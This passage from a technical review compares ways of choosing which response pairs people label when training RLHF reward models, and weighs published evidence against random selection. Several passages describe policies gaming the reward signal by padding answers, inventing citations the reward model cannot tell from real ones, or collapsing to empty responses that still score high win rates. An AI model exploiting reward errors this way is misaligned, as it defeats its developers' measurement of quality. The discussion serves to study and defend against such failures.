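The updates in steps 5 and 6 come from the extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Before each update, the filter slightly widens the belief to allow for the possibility that the right parameters have moved. This keeps the model responsive to new labels, but it also gradually discounts old labels that are still correct. The effect is small in the experiments, where 60 labels add at most 0.006 to a starting variance of 0.07. Over 10,000 labels, the same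 widening per label would add 1.0 to the variance in any direction that the labels did not test, so a large RLHF project would need to widen the belief much less at each update.

The filter also uses the same noise variance, 0.07, for every label. That is about right when one response wins 92% of the time, but the true variance is 0.25 when both are equally likely to win. The filter therefore gives too much weight to labels on close pairs.

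Training with active selection took about 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF, compared with nearly six hours with a Laplace approximation over the whole network. But the reward models had only two hidden layers of 64 units each, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of a large language model. They also designed it for the preferences of a single person, because one bell curve cannot represent two groups of labelers who want different things.

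### Asking only above a threshold

The rules so far rank a pool of pairs and label the top ones. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, instead consider one prompt at a time and decide whether to ask at all. Their algorithm, APPO, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Each round goes as follows:

1. Pick one response at random.
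2. Pick the response with the highest optimistic lead over it, which is the estimated reward gap plus a multiple of its error bar.
3. If the error bar on this pair is at or below a threshold Γ, use the two responses without asking for a label and leave the policy unchanged.
4. Otherwise, replace the response from step 2 with one drawn from the current policy and ask a labeler to compare it with the random one. Then make responses with high optimistic leads more probable.

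The guarantees depend on Δ, the smallest nonzero difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and any other response, across all prompts. If the best response to every prompt beats all the others by at least 0.5, then Δ is at least 0.5. Ignoring logarithms, Ji and colleagues prove bounds on total regret and on the number of labels of order

d² / Δ and d² / Δ²

Neither bound grows with the number of rounds. Regret here measures only how far the response from step 2, or its replacement, falls short of the best one.

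The threshold is low enough that when the algorithm does not ask for a label, its pick must be less than Δ worse than the best response. Every other response is at least Δ worse than the best, so the pick must be the best one, and skipping the question does no harm. The bound on the number of labels relies on each question narrowing the error bars, so that only a limited number of pairs can exceed the threshold. But step 4 changes one of the responses after the test, so the pair that people label may have a narrower error bar than the pair that triggered the question. The proof does not seem to account for this.

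With ten features, the bound on labels is of order 400 if Δ is 0.5 and 40,000 if Δ is 0.05. For language models, Δ is likely to be tiny, because a small change in wording can produce a response that is only slightly worse than the best one. The bound is then too large to be useful for setting a labeling budget. The algorithm also requires the value of Δ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but this could use up many of the labels the algorithm was supposed to save.

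Their practical version, ADPO, instead applies DPO and requests a human label only when the predicted reward gap is small, which makes it an entropy rule. With their main threshold of 1.5, it requests a label when the predicted winner has less than an 82% chance of being preferred. In the example, it would request labels for both pair A and pair B. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees for APPO do not apply to ADPO.

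On a dataset of about 62,000 pairs, ADPO used 16,000 labels with a threshold of 1.0, 24,000 with 1.3, 32,000 with 1.5 and 43,000 with 1.8. A developer with a fixed budget would have to guess the right threshold or adjust it along the way. When all the candidate pairs are available at once, it is simpler to rank them and label from the top until the money runs out.

For pairs above the threshold, ADPO trains on its own predicted winner as though a person had chosen it. This is risky under policy drift because, if the model confidently overrates padded responses, no person sees those comparisons and training on the predicted winners reinforces the mistake.

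### What policy drift does to these scores

Much of the evidence for these scores comes from experiments without policy drift. Dwaracherla and colleagues sampled all responses from one fixed language model, and Zhou and Biyik chose pairs from fixed datasets. Drift creates several further problems.

Error bars estimated from old responses can be far too narrow for new ones. Take the earlier example of readers who prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that. With enough labels on answers of 100 to 250 words, a linear reward model could estimate the upward slope to within 1%. When it compared a 400-word answer with a 500-word one, its error bar would be 1% of the predicted gap, but it would wrongly score the 500-word answer higher. The error bar reflects uncertainty about the slope but not the possibility that the relationship stops being linear.

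Ensembles can fail in the same way, especially when their heads share a frozen network. Suppose the policy starts inventing citations and the network represents real and invented ones almost identically. Every head then gives nearly the same score to a response with a real citation and one with an invented citation, and predicts a tie. The variance and the information gain are both close to zero, as they are for pair A, so a disagreement rule never selects the pair, even though a labeler who checks sources might prefer the real citation 95% of the time.

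Entropy does better here because it is highest for predicted ties, so selecting by entropy sends those pairs to labelers. This is a good reason to send a few apparent ties to several labelers each. If the labelers are split, the tie is probably real. If they nearly all choose the same response, the reward models are missing something that matters to people, and adding heads to the same network is unlikely to fix that. Dwaracherla and colleagues expect better performance from training the large network too. Asghari and colleagues train it, but only through a separate head that supplies the main reward estimate. They leave modelling uncertainty in its deeper layers to future work.

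A rule that favors high uncertainty can also select responses that the policy will never give. Random text, obscure languages and behaviors the policy no longer shows may all have wide error bars. Drawing candidates from the current policy, as Asghari and colleagues do, removes most of these responses. If candidates come from elsewhere, a developer could multiply each pair's information gain by how often the policy gives similar responses. A gain of 0.42 bits about a feature found in 0.1% of responses would then count for less than a gain of 0.05 bits about one found in 30%.

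That weighting undervalues a rare response that might be excellent, because training could soon make it common. It is better to consider whether the response could plausibly score high enough for training to favour it. If typical responses score 2, a response with an estimated reward of 1 and an error bar of 3 is worth labelling even if the policy rarely writes it now, while one with an estimated reward of -5 and an error bar of 1 can be ignored.

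### Testing calibration on fresh labels

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. To check this after the policy has changed, a developer can draw random pairs from the current policy, record the reward model's predictions, and have people label the pairs before using them for training. The pairs should be random because a selection rule would pick an unrepresentative set. The developer can run the same test on comparisons from the old policy that weren't used for training to see how much of any miscalibration is new.

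Zhou and Biyik use two standard measures. For expected calibration error, they divide the predictions into ten ranges, compare the average prediction in each range with the share of labels that agreed, and average the differences, giving more weight to ranges with more predictions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and the second-lowest Brier score. Zhou and Biyik measured both on one simulated walking task, using held-out comparisons from the same dataset, so the results do not show how PreferenceEKF would perform on responses from a changed policy.

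Small samples can make a well-calibrated reward model look badly calibrated. If 200 labels are split evenly across ten ranges of predicted probability, chance alone produces a calibration error of about 7 percentage points. Using four or five ranges reduces this error. If 40 of the pairs have predictions near 85%, but people choose the predicted winner in only 26 of them (65%), the model is probably overconfident, because the 20-point gap is larger than the margin of error of about 15 points.

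If the reward model is overconfident by a similar amount everywhere, shrinking all its predicted gaps by the same factor may correct it. This would not change which pairs an entropy rule picks, because the gaps would stay in the same order. It would change how many pairs fall below a threshold like ADPO's, and it could change how pairs rank by variance or information gain.

Calibrated predictions do not guarantee that disagreement is meaningful. Pairs A and B both have an average prediction of 50%, so both would pass a calibration check if half the labels went each way. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore also test the probability that a model gives to combinations of labels. Suppose two comparisons both depend on whether people like bulleted summaries, and half the heads predict a 90% chance that the bulleted version wins while the other half predict 10%. The ensemble then gives an 82%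 chance that both labels go the same way, whereas a single model that predicts 50% for each gives 50%. If such labels do tend to match, the heads' disagreement reflects something the ensemble can learn. In the paper's experiment, the epistemic neural network predicted single labels about as well as an ordinary reward model but predicted combinations much better.

A developer can run a similar check on fresh labels by dividing the pairs into those with high and low ensemble variance, then retraining the reward model on half the labels in each group. Its predictions for the other half should improve more in the high-variance group. If they don't, the variance is a poor guide to what the reward model can learn about the new policy, and random pairs would be a better choice for the next batch of labels.

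## Picking pairs for coverage

The uncertainty and disagreement rules score each pair separately, so they can fill a batch with near-duplicates. Coverage-based selection scores a pair by how much it adds to the comparisons already chosen, which requires a measure of how similar two comparisons are. Most methods represent a comparison by the difference between its two responses' features, written ψ in the error-bar formula and z here. These features usually come from the layer just before the reward model's output. Two pairs that each compare a bulleted answer with a plain one should have similar z vectors, even when their prompts differ.

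These rules only spread labels over the responses in the candidate pool, so they can't make up for poor policy coverage.

### Greedy k-center selection

The simplest coverage rule repeatedly takes the pair farthest from those it already has:

1. Represent every candidate pair as a vector.
2. Start from the labeled pairs, or from one random pair if there are none.
3. For each remaining candidate, find the distance to the nearest chosen pair.
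4. Choose the candidate for which this distance is largest.
5. Update the distances and repeat until the batch is full.

Suppose length is the only feature, and the responses in five candidate pairs differ by 0, 10, 20, 90 and 100 words. Starting from the 0-word pair, the greedy rule picks the 100-word pair and then the 20-word pair. Each of the two leftover pairs is within 10 words of a chosen one. The greedy rule isn't always optimal, but the largest distance from a leftover pair to its nearest chosen pair is at most twice what it would be with the best batch of the same size.

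The rule doesn't use the reward model's predictions, so it can request labels for comparisons with obvious answers. The farthest pairs often contain an oddity, such as a reply in the wrong language. The rule also treats z and -z as far apart, although they are the same comparison with the responses swapped, so an implementation must correct for this. In simulated robot tests, Lee and colleagues found that coverage-based selection did no better than random choice.

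### Fisher information and D-optimal design

Optimal design is a branch of statistics that plans experiments to make estimates as precise as possible. For the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear reward, each comparison adds

p(1 - p) × z zᵀ

to a running total M, the Fisher information matrix. Here p is the predicted chance that the first response wins, and z zᵀ is the table of products of z's entries. The inverse of M approximates the variances and covariances of the reward model's weights, so a larger M means narrower error bars. The determinant of M condenses this into one number: the larger it is, the smaller the region of plausible weights. The D-optimal rule picks the pair that most raises the logarithm of the determinant.

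Take two features and start M at the identity matrix, which stands for weak prior knowledge. Four labels on pairs that differ by 1 along the first axis, each with even odds, add 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the first entry. M is now diag(2, 1), and its determinant is 2. The next label could be any of these:

| Next label | New matrix | Gain in log-determinant | Shrinkage of the plausible region |
|---|---|---|---|
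| First axis, even odds | diag(2.25, 1) | 0.118 | 5.7% |
| Second axis, even odds | diag(2, 1.25) | 0.223 | 10.6% |
| Second axis, 95% certain | diag(2, 1.0475) | 0.046 | 2.3% |

The rule selects the comparison on the untested axis when the outcomes of both comparisons are uncertain. But if the outcome on the untested axis is nearly certain, a fifth label on the familiar axis is more valuable. The rule therefore balances novelty against informativeness, whereas k-center selection uses only novelty.

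The gain from adding one pair is

log(1 + p(1 - p) × zᵀ M⁻¹ z)

The last factor is the squared error bar on the reward gap. When error bars are small, this factor ranks pairs in the same order as expected information gain, so the first pick is nearly the same as under a disagreement rule. The picks differ from the second one on, because this rule updates M after each choice, which lowers the value of similar pairs.

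The most informative pair can have a clear favourite, because a larger feature difference usually also makes the outcome more predictable. Suppose each unit of difference along an axis changes the reward gap by 1. A pair with no difference has even odds and adds nothing to M. A difference of 1 gives the favourite a 73% chance of winning and adds 0.20, a difference of 2.4 gives 92% and adds 0.44, and a difference of 5 gives over 99% and adds 0.17. The most informative comparison along this axis is one where the favourite wins about 92% of the time.

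Real reward models have far more than two features. One built on a language model with 7 billion parameters typically has 4,096, so 1,000 labels leave at least 3,096 directions untested. With so few labels, the determinant would be zero without the added identity matrix. For the first few thousand labels, almost every pair looks new in some direction.

### Active reward modeling

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied D-optimal design to the last layer of a small neural reward model that took as input a language model's representation of each prompt and response. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and sampled 20,000 candidate pairs. They selected 125 to 1,000 of these pairs, had a gold reward model label them, and retrained the whole reward model.

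Finding the exact best batch would mean comparing far too many subsets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this as the reason researchers rarely optimise whole batches for diversity. Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They start with every candidate included, calculate for each pair how much the determinant would fall if that pair alone counted slightly less, and label the pairs with the largest effect. A common kind of pair scores low because the pool contains many similar pairs. However, two copies of a rare pair get the same high score, so the shortcut can select both.

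They compared eight rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and five runs each. They measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each new prompt, and how good its top choice was. D-optimal selection did best and varied least between runs, both in its plain form and in a version that includes past labels in M. The rules it beat included entropy and a Bayesian disagreement rule for batches. It also beat a version of the determinant rule without the p(1 - p) factor, so covering the features was not enough by itself.

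Smaller batches helped the D-optimal rules, presumably because each retraining improves the features and the estimates of p. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts also made most rules more efficient, especially the entropy rule. A gold model can compare these easily because it scores each response separately. A person asked whether a poem is better than an answer to a tax question may have no stable opinion, so this gain may not carry over to human labelers.

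### Labels only where the winner is unclear

D-optimal design tries to estimate all the weights well, even where the current estimate already settles which response wins. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set a narrower goal, which is to predict the winner of every pair in the pool. The difficulty of a pool is then

ρ = min over designs of max over pairs of (zᵀ M⁻¹ z) / gap²

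A design is the share of labels each pair receives, M is the resulting information per label, and the gap is the true difference in reward. The smaller a pair's gap, the narrower its error bar needs to be.

Zhao and Jun prove that the number of labels their algorithm needs has a leading term proportional to ρ, up to logarithms. They also prove a lower bound for any method that identifies every winner with high probability. ρ is at most about 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound if no gap in the pool exceeds 3, and at most about 19 times if no gap exceeds 5.

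The theorem's other terms are too large to be useful for planning a real project. With 100 features, the warm-up stage alone requires more than 13 million labels under the theorem's formula. The algorithm also has to repeat all the comparisons from its main rounds, because the error bound for the final model holds only if the choice of pairs didn't depend on the answers.

Their practical alternative picks the pair with the largest value of

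error bar - |estimated gap|

If three pairs have estimated gaps of 8 ± 2, 0.5 ± 1 and 0 ± 0.2, picking the pair with the widest error bar selects the first, whose winner is already clear. Picking by highest entropy selects the third, which is close to a known tie. This rule selects the second, where the winner is unclear and the error bar is still wide.

One constructed example has d separate features, and every gap is 1 except one, which is a small ε. Picking by error bar takes on the order of d / ε² labels because it keeps testing every feature until it resolves the hardest one. The new rule takes on the order of d + 1 / ε² labels. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, picking by error bar takes about 10,000 labels and the new rule about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

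The experiments used Anthropic's human-labeled pairs, a frozen language model with 2 billion parameters, and a linear reward layer. Over 50 runs with batches of 50 labels, reward models trained on pairs chosen by the new rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained using five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while entropy selection started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal design ignoring the labels, though the version they define uses them through p. When the reward models picked the best of eight responses, the new rule's advantage over D-optimal selection was smaller, and some confidence intervals in this test included zero.

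Predicting which response wins is also not enough for RLHF, because training amplifies errors in the predicted reward gap between two responses even when the predicted winner is right.

### Spreading labels over prompts

Melo and colleagues combine disagreement with coverage of prompts in a method called BAL-PM. Its score for a pair is

information gain + w × [log D - g(n + 1) / d]

The bracket estimates how much the prompt would add to the entropy of the labeled prompts, which is higher when those prompts are more spread out. D is twice the distance from the prompt to its k-th nearest neighbour, n is the number of chosen prompts within that neighbourhood, and d is the number of features. g is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. After each pick, BAL-PM updates n for nearby prompts, which lowers their scores. The information gain stays fixed until the batch is complete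 and the ensemble has trained on the new labels.

The BAL-PM experiments used human comparisons of Reddit summaries, with about 93,000 pairs for selection and training. BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out human preferences equally well. On news summaries, which were not in the pool, it needed 68% fewer. Selecting pairs by information gain alone was no better than random selection on Reddit but helped on news. With frozen language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM's savings on Reddit were 32% and 31%, so the method was still useful with larger models.

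Picking pairs by information gain alone fails in large part because it repeats prompts. About 70% of the prompts in each of its batches were distinct, while nearly all of BAL-PM's batches had no repeats. The data had about 14,000 distinct prompts, with between six and seven pairs per prompt. Part of BAL-PM's saving may therefore come from avoiding repeats, which a developer could do simply by drawing one random pair per prompt. The main comparisons did not include this baseline.

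BAL-PM also measures variety only in prompts, so a batch with 500 different questions could still compare a long answer with a short one every time. Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts may score highly if their features are scattered. They evaluated the preference model's predictions but did not use them to train a policy.

### Choosing who labels each pair

A label's value also depends on the person who provides it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each labeler a consistency c for each type of question. The labeler's chance of choosing the better response is 1 / (1 + exp(-c × gap)), and the label adds

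c² × p(1 - p) × z zᵀ

to the information matrix. Their algorithm calculates the determinant for every combination of pair and labeler, requests the best one, refits the reward model and repeats.

The most consistent labeler is provably not always the most informative. For example, a labeler with c = 2 is more consistent than one with c = 1. When the reward gap is 0.5, the more consistent labeler provides about 3.3 times as much information. When the gap is 3, the less consistent one provides about 4.6 times as much. At that gap, the more consistent labeler would choose the better response 99.8% of the time, which reveals little about the gap's size. The less consistent labeler's occasional mistakes help measure it, provided the developer knows how often they occur.

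With enough labels, choosing pairs and labelers together gives a determinant at least as high as choosing only one of them and picking the other at random. The proof assumes the developer knows every c. In practice, the developer has to estimate these values from past labels, as Liu and colleagues do in one experiment on PRISM, a dataset that records which person made each choice.

They suggest that legal questions should therefore not go only to lawyers. This is sound if everyone has the same preferences and differs only in how consistently they apply them. But if lawyers prefer precise answers and other people prefer simple ones, adding non-lawyers changes what the reward model learns. A developer has to decide whose preferences count before optimising who gets which question.

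### Aiming the design at the current policy

A D-optimal rule reduces uncertainty in every direction, including directions in which the policy's responses no longer vary. Hu and colleagues found in robot tasks that improving the reward model everywhere may not improve the policy. A rule for a drifting policy could instead choose the batch that minimises

average of zᵀ M⁻¹ z over pairs (a, b) drawn from π_now

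Here a and b are two responses to the same prompt from the current policy, and z is their feature difference. This criterion is the squared error bar on the reward gap between a and b, averaged over such pairs. It equals the trace of M⁻¹S, where S is the average of z zᵀ over the same pairs. Statisticians call this kind of criterion V-optimal.

In the earlier example, M = diag(2, 1). If the current policy's responses vary mostly along the first axis, with S = diag(1, 0.05), the average squared error is 1/2 + 0.05 = 0.55. An even-odds label on the first axis lowers this error by 0.056, while one on the second lowers it by 0.01. The rule therefore picks the first axis, whereas D-optimal design would pick the second.

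Shen and colleagues preferred D-optimality partly because it doesn't require specifying which responses the reward model will have to judge. In RLHF, a developer can find out which responses those are by sampling from the policy. The pairs used to calculate S need no labels, so producing a few thousand of them takes only computing time.

No published experiment appears to have tested this exact criterion on a language model during RLHF. Zhao and Jun list a design that targets the overall goal of RLHF as future work. The closest tested method is for robots, by Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*. It works as follows:

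1. Score each stored attempt by the log-probability that the current policy would take the same actions.
2. Sample attempts in proportion to how far their scores exceed the average, and ignore those below it. Cut the sampled attempts into clips and pair them at random.
3. Discard pairs on which every reward model in an ensemble predicts the same winner.
4. Rank the rest by the difference between the highest and lowest predicted win probabilities.
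5. Group the top pairs into clusters and request a label for the pair nearest the centre of each.

DUO can use an old attempt if the policy would still behave that way, whereas the method of Hu and colleagues takes only the latest attempts. On simulated walking and object-handling tasks, DUO outperformed existing methods with the same number of labels or fewer, and Feng and colleagues report that each component contributed. This supports combining relevance to the current policy with uncertainty and variety, but DUO does not calculate the average error above. Applying DUO to language models would require a correction for length, since longer responses almost always have lower total log-probabilities.

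A serious flaw in the criterion is that it ignores features shared by all of the current policy's responses. If every response is padded, two of them will not differ in padding, so S is zero in that direction and the criterion assigns no value to labels about padding. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a related problem in an existing exploration method. Comparing two of the current policy's responses reduces uncertainty about how they compare with each other, but not the possibly larger uncertainty about how they compare with a baseline response.

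One remedy is to calculate S from a mixture that also includes pairs of current and starting-policy responses. In the example, once the second entry of S exceeds about 0.28, the next label goes to the second axis. The right mixture is an open question, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments, robots did worse when labelers saw more old behaviour. The candidate pool also has to contain pairs with suitable contrasts. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore combines optimal design with randomised exploration, and updates infrequently to reduce the labelers' workload.

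### When the features go stale

All these calculations assume that a feature means the same thing from one round to the next, but retraining the reward model can change its meaning. Suppose the retrained network swaps the two axes in the example. Under the new features, the old labels give diag(1, 2), but the stored matrix is still diag(2, 1), so the D-optimal rule picks the axis that people have already tested for the next label.

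The remedy is to run every labeled response through the new network and rebuild M from the new features and predictions. For 10,000 comparisons, this means processing 20,000 responses, which costs very little compared with the labels. Rebuilding also corrects the p(1 - p) factors. If a pair that had even odds now has a 95% favourite, its contribution for a feature difference of 1 falls from 0.25 to 0.0475.

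Freezing the network keeps the axes from changing. Zhao and Jun do this partly because updating the whole network can distort its features. BAL-PM's network is also frozen, and its prompt features would remain valid as the policy drifts, at least for single questions. But these features describe only the prompts, so they would not reflect any change in the responses.

A frozen network may also be unable to represent the policy's new behaviour. If real and invented citations produce the same features, z is zero for a pair that differs only in its citations, and D-optimal selection misses the pair just as a disagreement rule does. Recomputing the features doesn't help until the network has learned the distinction. According to Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey, researchers have not fully studied how well these linear approximations work for deep reward models. A developer who uses them should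 therefore reserve part of each batch for random pairs from the current policy, so that people see some pairs regardless of whether the features differ.

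## Checking whether selection saves labels compared with random choice

Random choice is a strong baseline. It takes almost no computing, is unaffected by a badly calibrated reward model, and usually produces varied batches without deliberate design. A selection rule has to beat random choice by enough to justify the extra computing and the work of building the rule. Published results conflict on whether selection rules do this, partly because some experiments also change other parts of the training.

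### What a fair comparison requires

The selected pairs and the random pairs should come from the same candidate pool. If the selection rule picks from the current policy's responses while the random control uses an old dataset, any advantage may come from the fresher responses. The two pools can't stay identical over several rounds, because different labels produce different policies, which write different responses. But both pools should still be filled by the same procedure, including which models supply the responses and how many they write per prompt.

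Both versions also need the same number of labels and the same training. The count should include any labels used to tune the rule or choose the best checkpoint. If the rule needs an ensemble, the control should have one too, because averaging several reward models can improve their scores by itself, and that improvement would otherwise be attributed to selection.

One run of each version is not enough. Suppose the win rates of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Chance could then produce a gap between the averages of up to about 7 points with three runs of each version, or up to about 3 points with ten runs of each.

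Small differences in win rate between selection and random choice look much larger when researchers convert them into labels saved. They do this by estimating how many randomly chosen labels it would take to reach the same result. If each doubling of the labels raises the win rate by 1 point, a 1-point advantage counts as saving half the labels, and a 3-point advantage that arose by chance counts as an eightfold saving.

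Researchers should also include a measure of the final policy that does not depend on the model that supplied the labels. They should report computing costs too, because a selection rule that saves money with human labels may not do so with cheap AI labels.

A developer can run a smaller test within a real project by choosing half of a round's pairs at random and half with the selection method, training one reward model on each half, and comparing the two models on fresh random pairs. If the models predict different winners on 150 of 1,000 test pairs, a difference in accuracy of about 2.5 points is convincing. This test measures only the reward model, but it takes far less compute than training several policies.

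### Robots and games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested random choice alongside their experiment on gathering every label at the start. On some tasks, the agent performed worse when they used their usual rule, picking the pairs with the highest ensemble variance, than when they picked pairs at random. The comparison was reasonably fair because they changed only the selection rule and averaged several runs of each task. A possible explanation is that reward models disagree most about unusual behaviour, which the agent may soon abandon.

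Lee and colleagues got a better result for selection. On a simulated four-legged robot, they compared six ways of choosing pairs from the same kind of buffer, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels and ten runs each. Disagreement and entropy both beat random choice. Coverage did not, and took longer to run. Shortlisting uncertain pairs and then choosing a varied subset did worse than using uncertainty alone.

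This is the best controlled of the robot experiments, but it covers a single task. The coverage result may also reflect a crude measure of distance, since Lee and colleagues joined the states of the two clips into one list of numbers and did not correct for their order.

In one version of the test, the simulated labeler could call two clips equally good. The uncertainty-based rules led to more ties than random choice did but still resulted in better policies. Comparing clips of nearly equal quality therefore seems to be worth some labels, at least when labelers can report a tie.

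In these tests, the pool of candidate comparisons came from the robot's past behaviour. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that a selection rule can beat random choice within such a pool and still lose to random choice from more recent behaviour.

The most recent robot test shows a smaller benefit. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train agents to balance the preferences of several simulated labelers, using a separate reward model for each. They normally pick pairs at random, but on a simulated running cheetah they also tried generating ten times as many pairs as they needed and labeling those with the highest entropy. Over five runs, this was consistently but only modestly better than random selection.

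Adikari and colleagues conclude that clip length matters more than the choice of clips. With 300 labels from each labeler, single-step clips gave faster early progress, but 50-step clips gave better final results. However, the candidates did not change during their experiment, because all the comparisons came from a buffer that an exploring agent had filled before training began.

### A tenfold saving with online training

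Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report a much larger saving for language models. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters in four ways:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Choice of pair | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting policy | Random | One reward model, then one policy |
| Periodic RLHF | A new policy every 25,600 labels | Random | Both retrained from their starting points on all labels so far |
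| Online RLHF | Current policy | Random pair from 16 responses | Both updated after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Infomax pair from 16 responses | As in online RLHF, with an added ensemble |

The simulated labeler was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human judgments. Its labels were sampled from its predicted win probabilities, so they were noisy on close comparisons, as a person's would be. The 200,000 training prompts were all different and ranged from creative writing to mathematics.

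Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Earlier work on active exploration reportedly reduced the number of labels by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

The tenfold figure compares the last algorithm in the table with the first, so it includes the effect of every difference between them. One difference is the fresh responses, and another is that the online algorithms do more policy training per label. Offline RLHF trains the policy on one random pair per prompt, in both orders. Online RLHF trains it on the labeled pair and on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest out of 16. It then trains on the highest- and lowest-scored responses to a second batch of prompts, without requesting labels for them.

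Online RLHF also includes a fix for a common failure, in which the win rate rises for a while and then collapses. The fix changes the policy update and is separate from the choice of which pairs people label. The update normally pushes a response up or down according to its predicted chance of beating another response, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge. With a nudge of 0.05, for example, a response with a 70% chance of winning gets a push of +0.25 instead of +0.20, and its rival gets -0.15 instead of -0.20. The nudge prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

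Comparing the last two algorithms is the fair test of infomax. Both sample 16 responses from the current policy and request a label for one pair per prompt, but the control picks its pair at random instead of using infomax. Their reward models differ slightly, because information-directed exploration uses a larger network to turn the language model's output into a score. The larger network probably doesn't explain the gain, since it did not help the other algorithms.

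Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring "enormous gains in data efficiency". They do not report how many labels infomax saves compared with choosing pairs at random, the computing times, or the number of runs behind each curve. The same simulated labeler judged the final policies, on 1,000 new prompts, so the test could not detect whether a policy had learned to exploit that labeler's errors. The experiment is good evidence for the whole system, but it leaves uncertain how much selection contributes.

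The paper's headline figure of a 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. To get it, Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to the win rates of information-directed exploration and offline RLHF:

w(n) = 1 - 0.5 × (n / a)^(-b)

Here n is the number of labels, and each algorithm has its own a and b. The curves predict that information-directed exploration with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion. One billion is 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the measured comparison.

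The projection is very sensitive to the exponents. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at 1 million, the exponent b must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.5, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 70 times, and if the exponents were equal, it would stay at 10 times. The formula also assumes both win rates keep climbing toward 100%. If information-directed exploration levelled off earlier, the projected saving would shrink.

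### Random pairs in online DPO

Lee and colleagues (2026) tested selection against random choice directly in *Random Is Hard to Beat* and found no consistent benefit. They used online DPO to train four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, the current policy wrote several responses to each prompt, a judge labeled some pairs, and DPO updated the policy. Selection and random choice used the same number of labels and the same training, with three runs of each.

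The judges varied widely in quality. Three were reward models. Oh and colleagues chose DeBERTa as a weak judge, Skywork as a strong one and Beaver as a specialist in safety. The others were three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. The three tasks trained the models to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions well. Not every task used every model and judge, and there were 27 combinations in all.

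The selection rule first keeps the prompts for which the policy has the highest entropy, meaning that its responses are the least predictable. From these, it picks the pairs with the largest reward gap, as implied by DPO. This is very different from disagreement-based selection. Entropy measures how varied the policy's responses are, not uncertainty about which response people prefer. The reward-gap step favours pairs whose winner the policy already predicts with confidence, and there is no ensemble to show whether that confidence is based on many labels or none.

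Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, and selection in 10. Many of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. With the GPT-5 judges, however, random choice won in all six combinations, and some of the gaps were large. When GPT-5 mini judged harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B had a win rate of 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with selected ones. When the full GPT-5 judged general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B had a win rate of 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with selected ones, so selection left the model no better than it was before training. This selection rule seems to have done some harm.

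Oh and colleagues also used seven standard benchmarks to measure whether training damaged the models' general abilities. Selection sometimes looked much better than random choice on these benchmarks. On the harmlessness task with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's average accuracy fell by 9.6 points with random pairs but rose by 0.1 with selection. With the DeBERTa judge, it fell by 12.4 points with random pairs and by 0.4 with selection.

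The standard deviations of these averages are 16 and 14 points, about what one collapsed run out of three would produce. If each run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing whatever the method, all three runs would avoid collapse about 30% of the time. Selection did not prevent collapses on the general instructions task either. With Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B each lost more than 9 points on average under both methods. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under selection but gained 1.1 with random pairs. Over all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six with random choice and in three with selection, which is only weak evidence that selection protects a model.

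The collapses do show that a judge's win rate alone can make a failed run look like a success. In one run of Gemma-2B with the Beaver judge, Oh and colleagues tracked a sample of 16 responses, which averaged 206 characters before training and 4 after 300 steps. By step 500 all 16 were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%.

Oh and colleagues argue that the extra computing makes selection even harder to justify. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds with random choice, a factor of 20.2. This objection is serious when an AI model supplies the labels but weak when people do, because a human label costs a dollar or more. If renting the graphics processor cost $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds would cost about 14 cents, spread over a whole batch of pairs. If this rule had saved even a fifth of the labels, the extra computing would have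 been worth paying for.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so their result does not rule out other kinds. They note that rules based on diversity might behave differently. They suggest that random pairs do well because pretraining already provides most of what the model needs, and the model's own responses supply enough variety. The experiment is consistent with this explanation, but also with the simpler one that the rule they tested was poor.

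### Rules that seek large quality gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tested several selection rules on the same prompts and found that some did much better than random choice while others did worse. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open models wrote one response each. A rule picked two of these, an AI judge chose the better one, and an ensemble of 20 reward models updated its estimates after every 64 prompts. A separate 8-billion-parameter model was then trained on the completed dataset.

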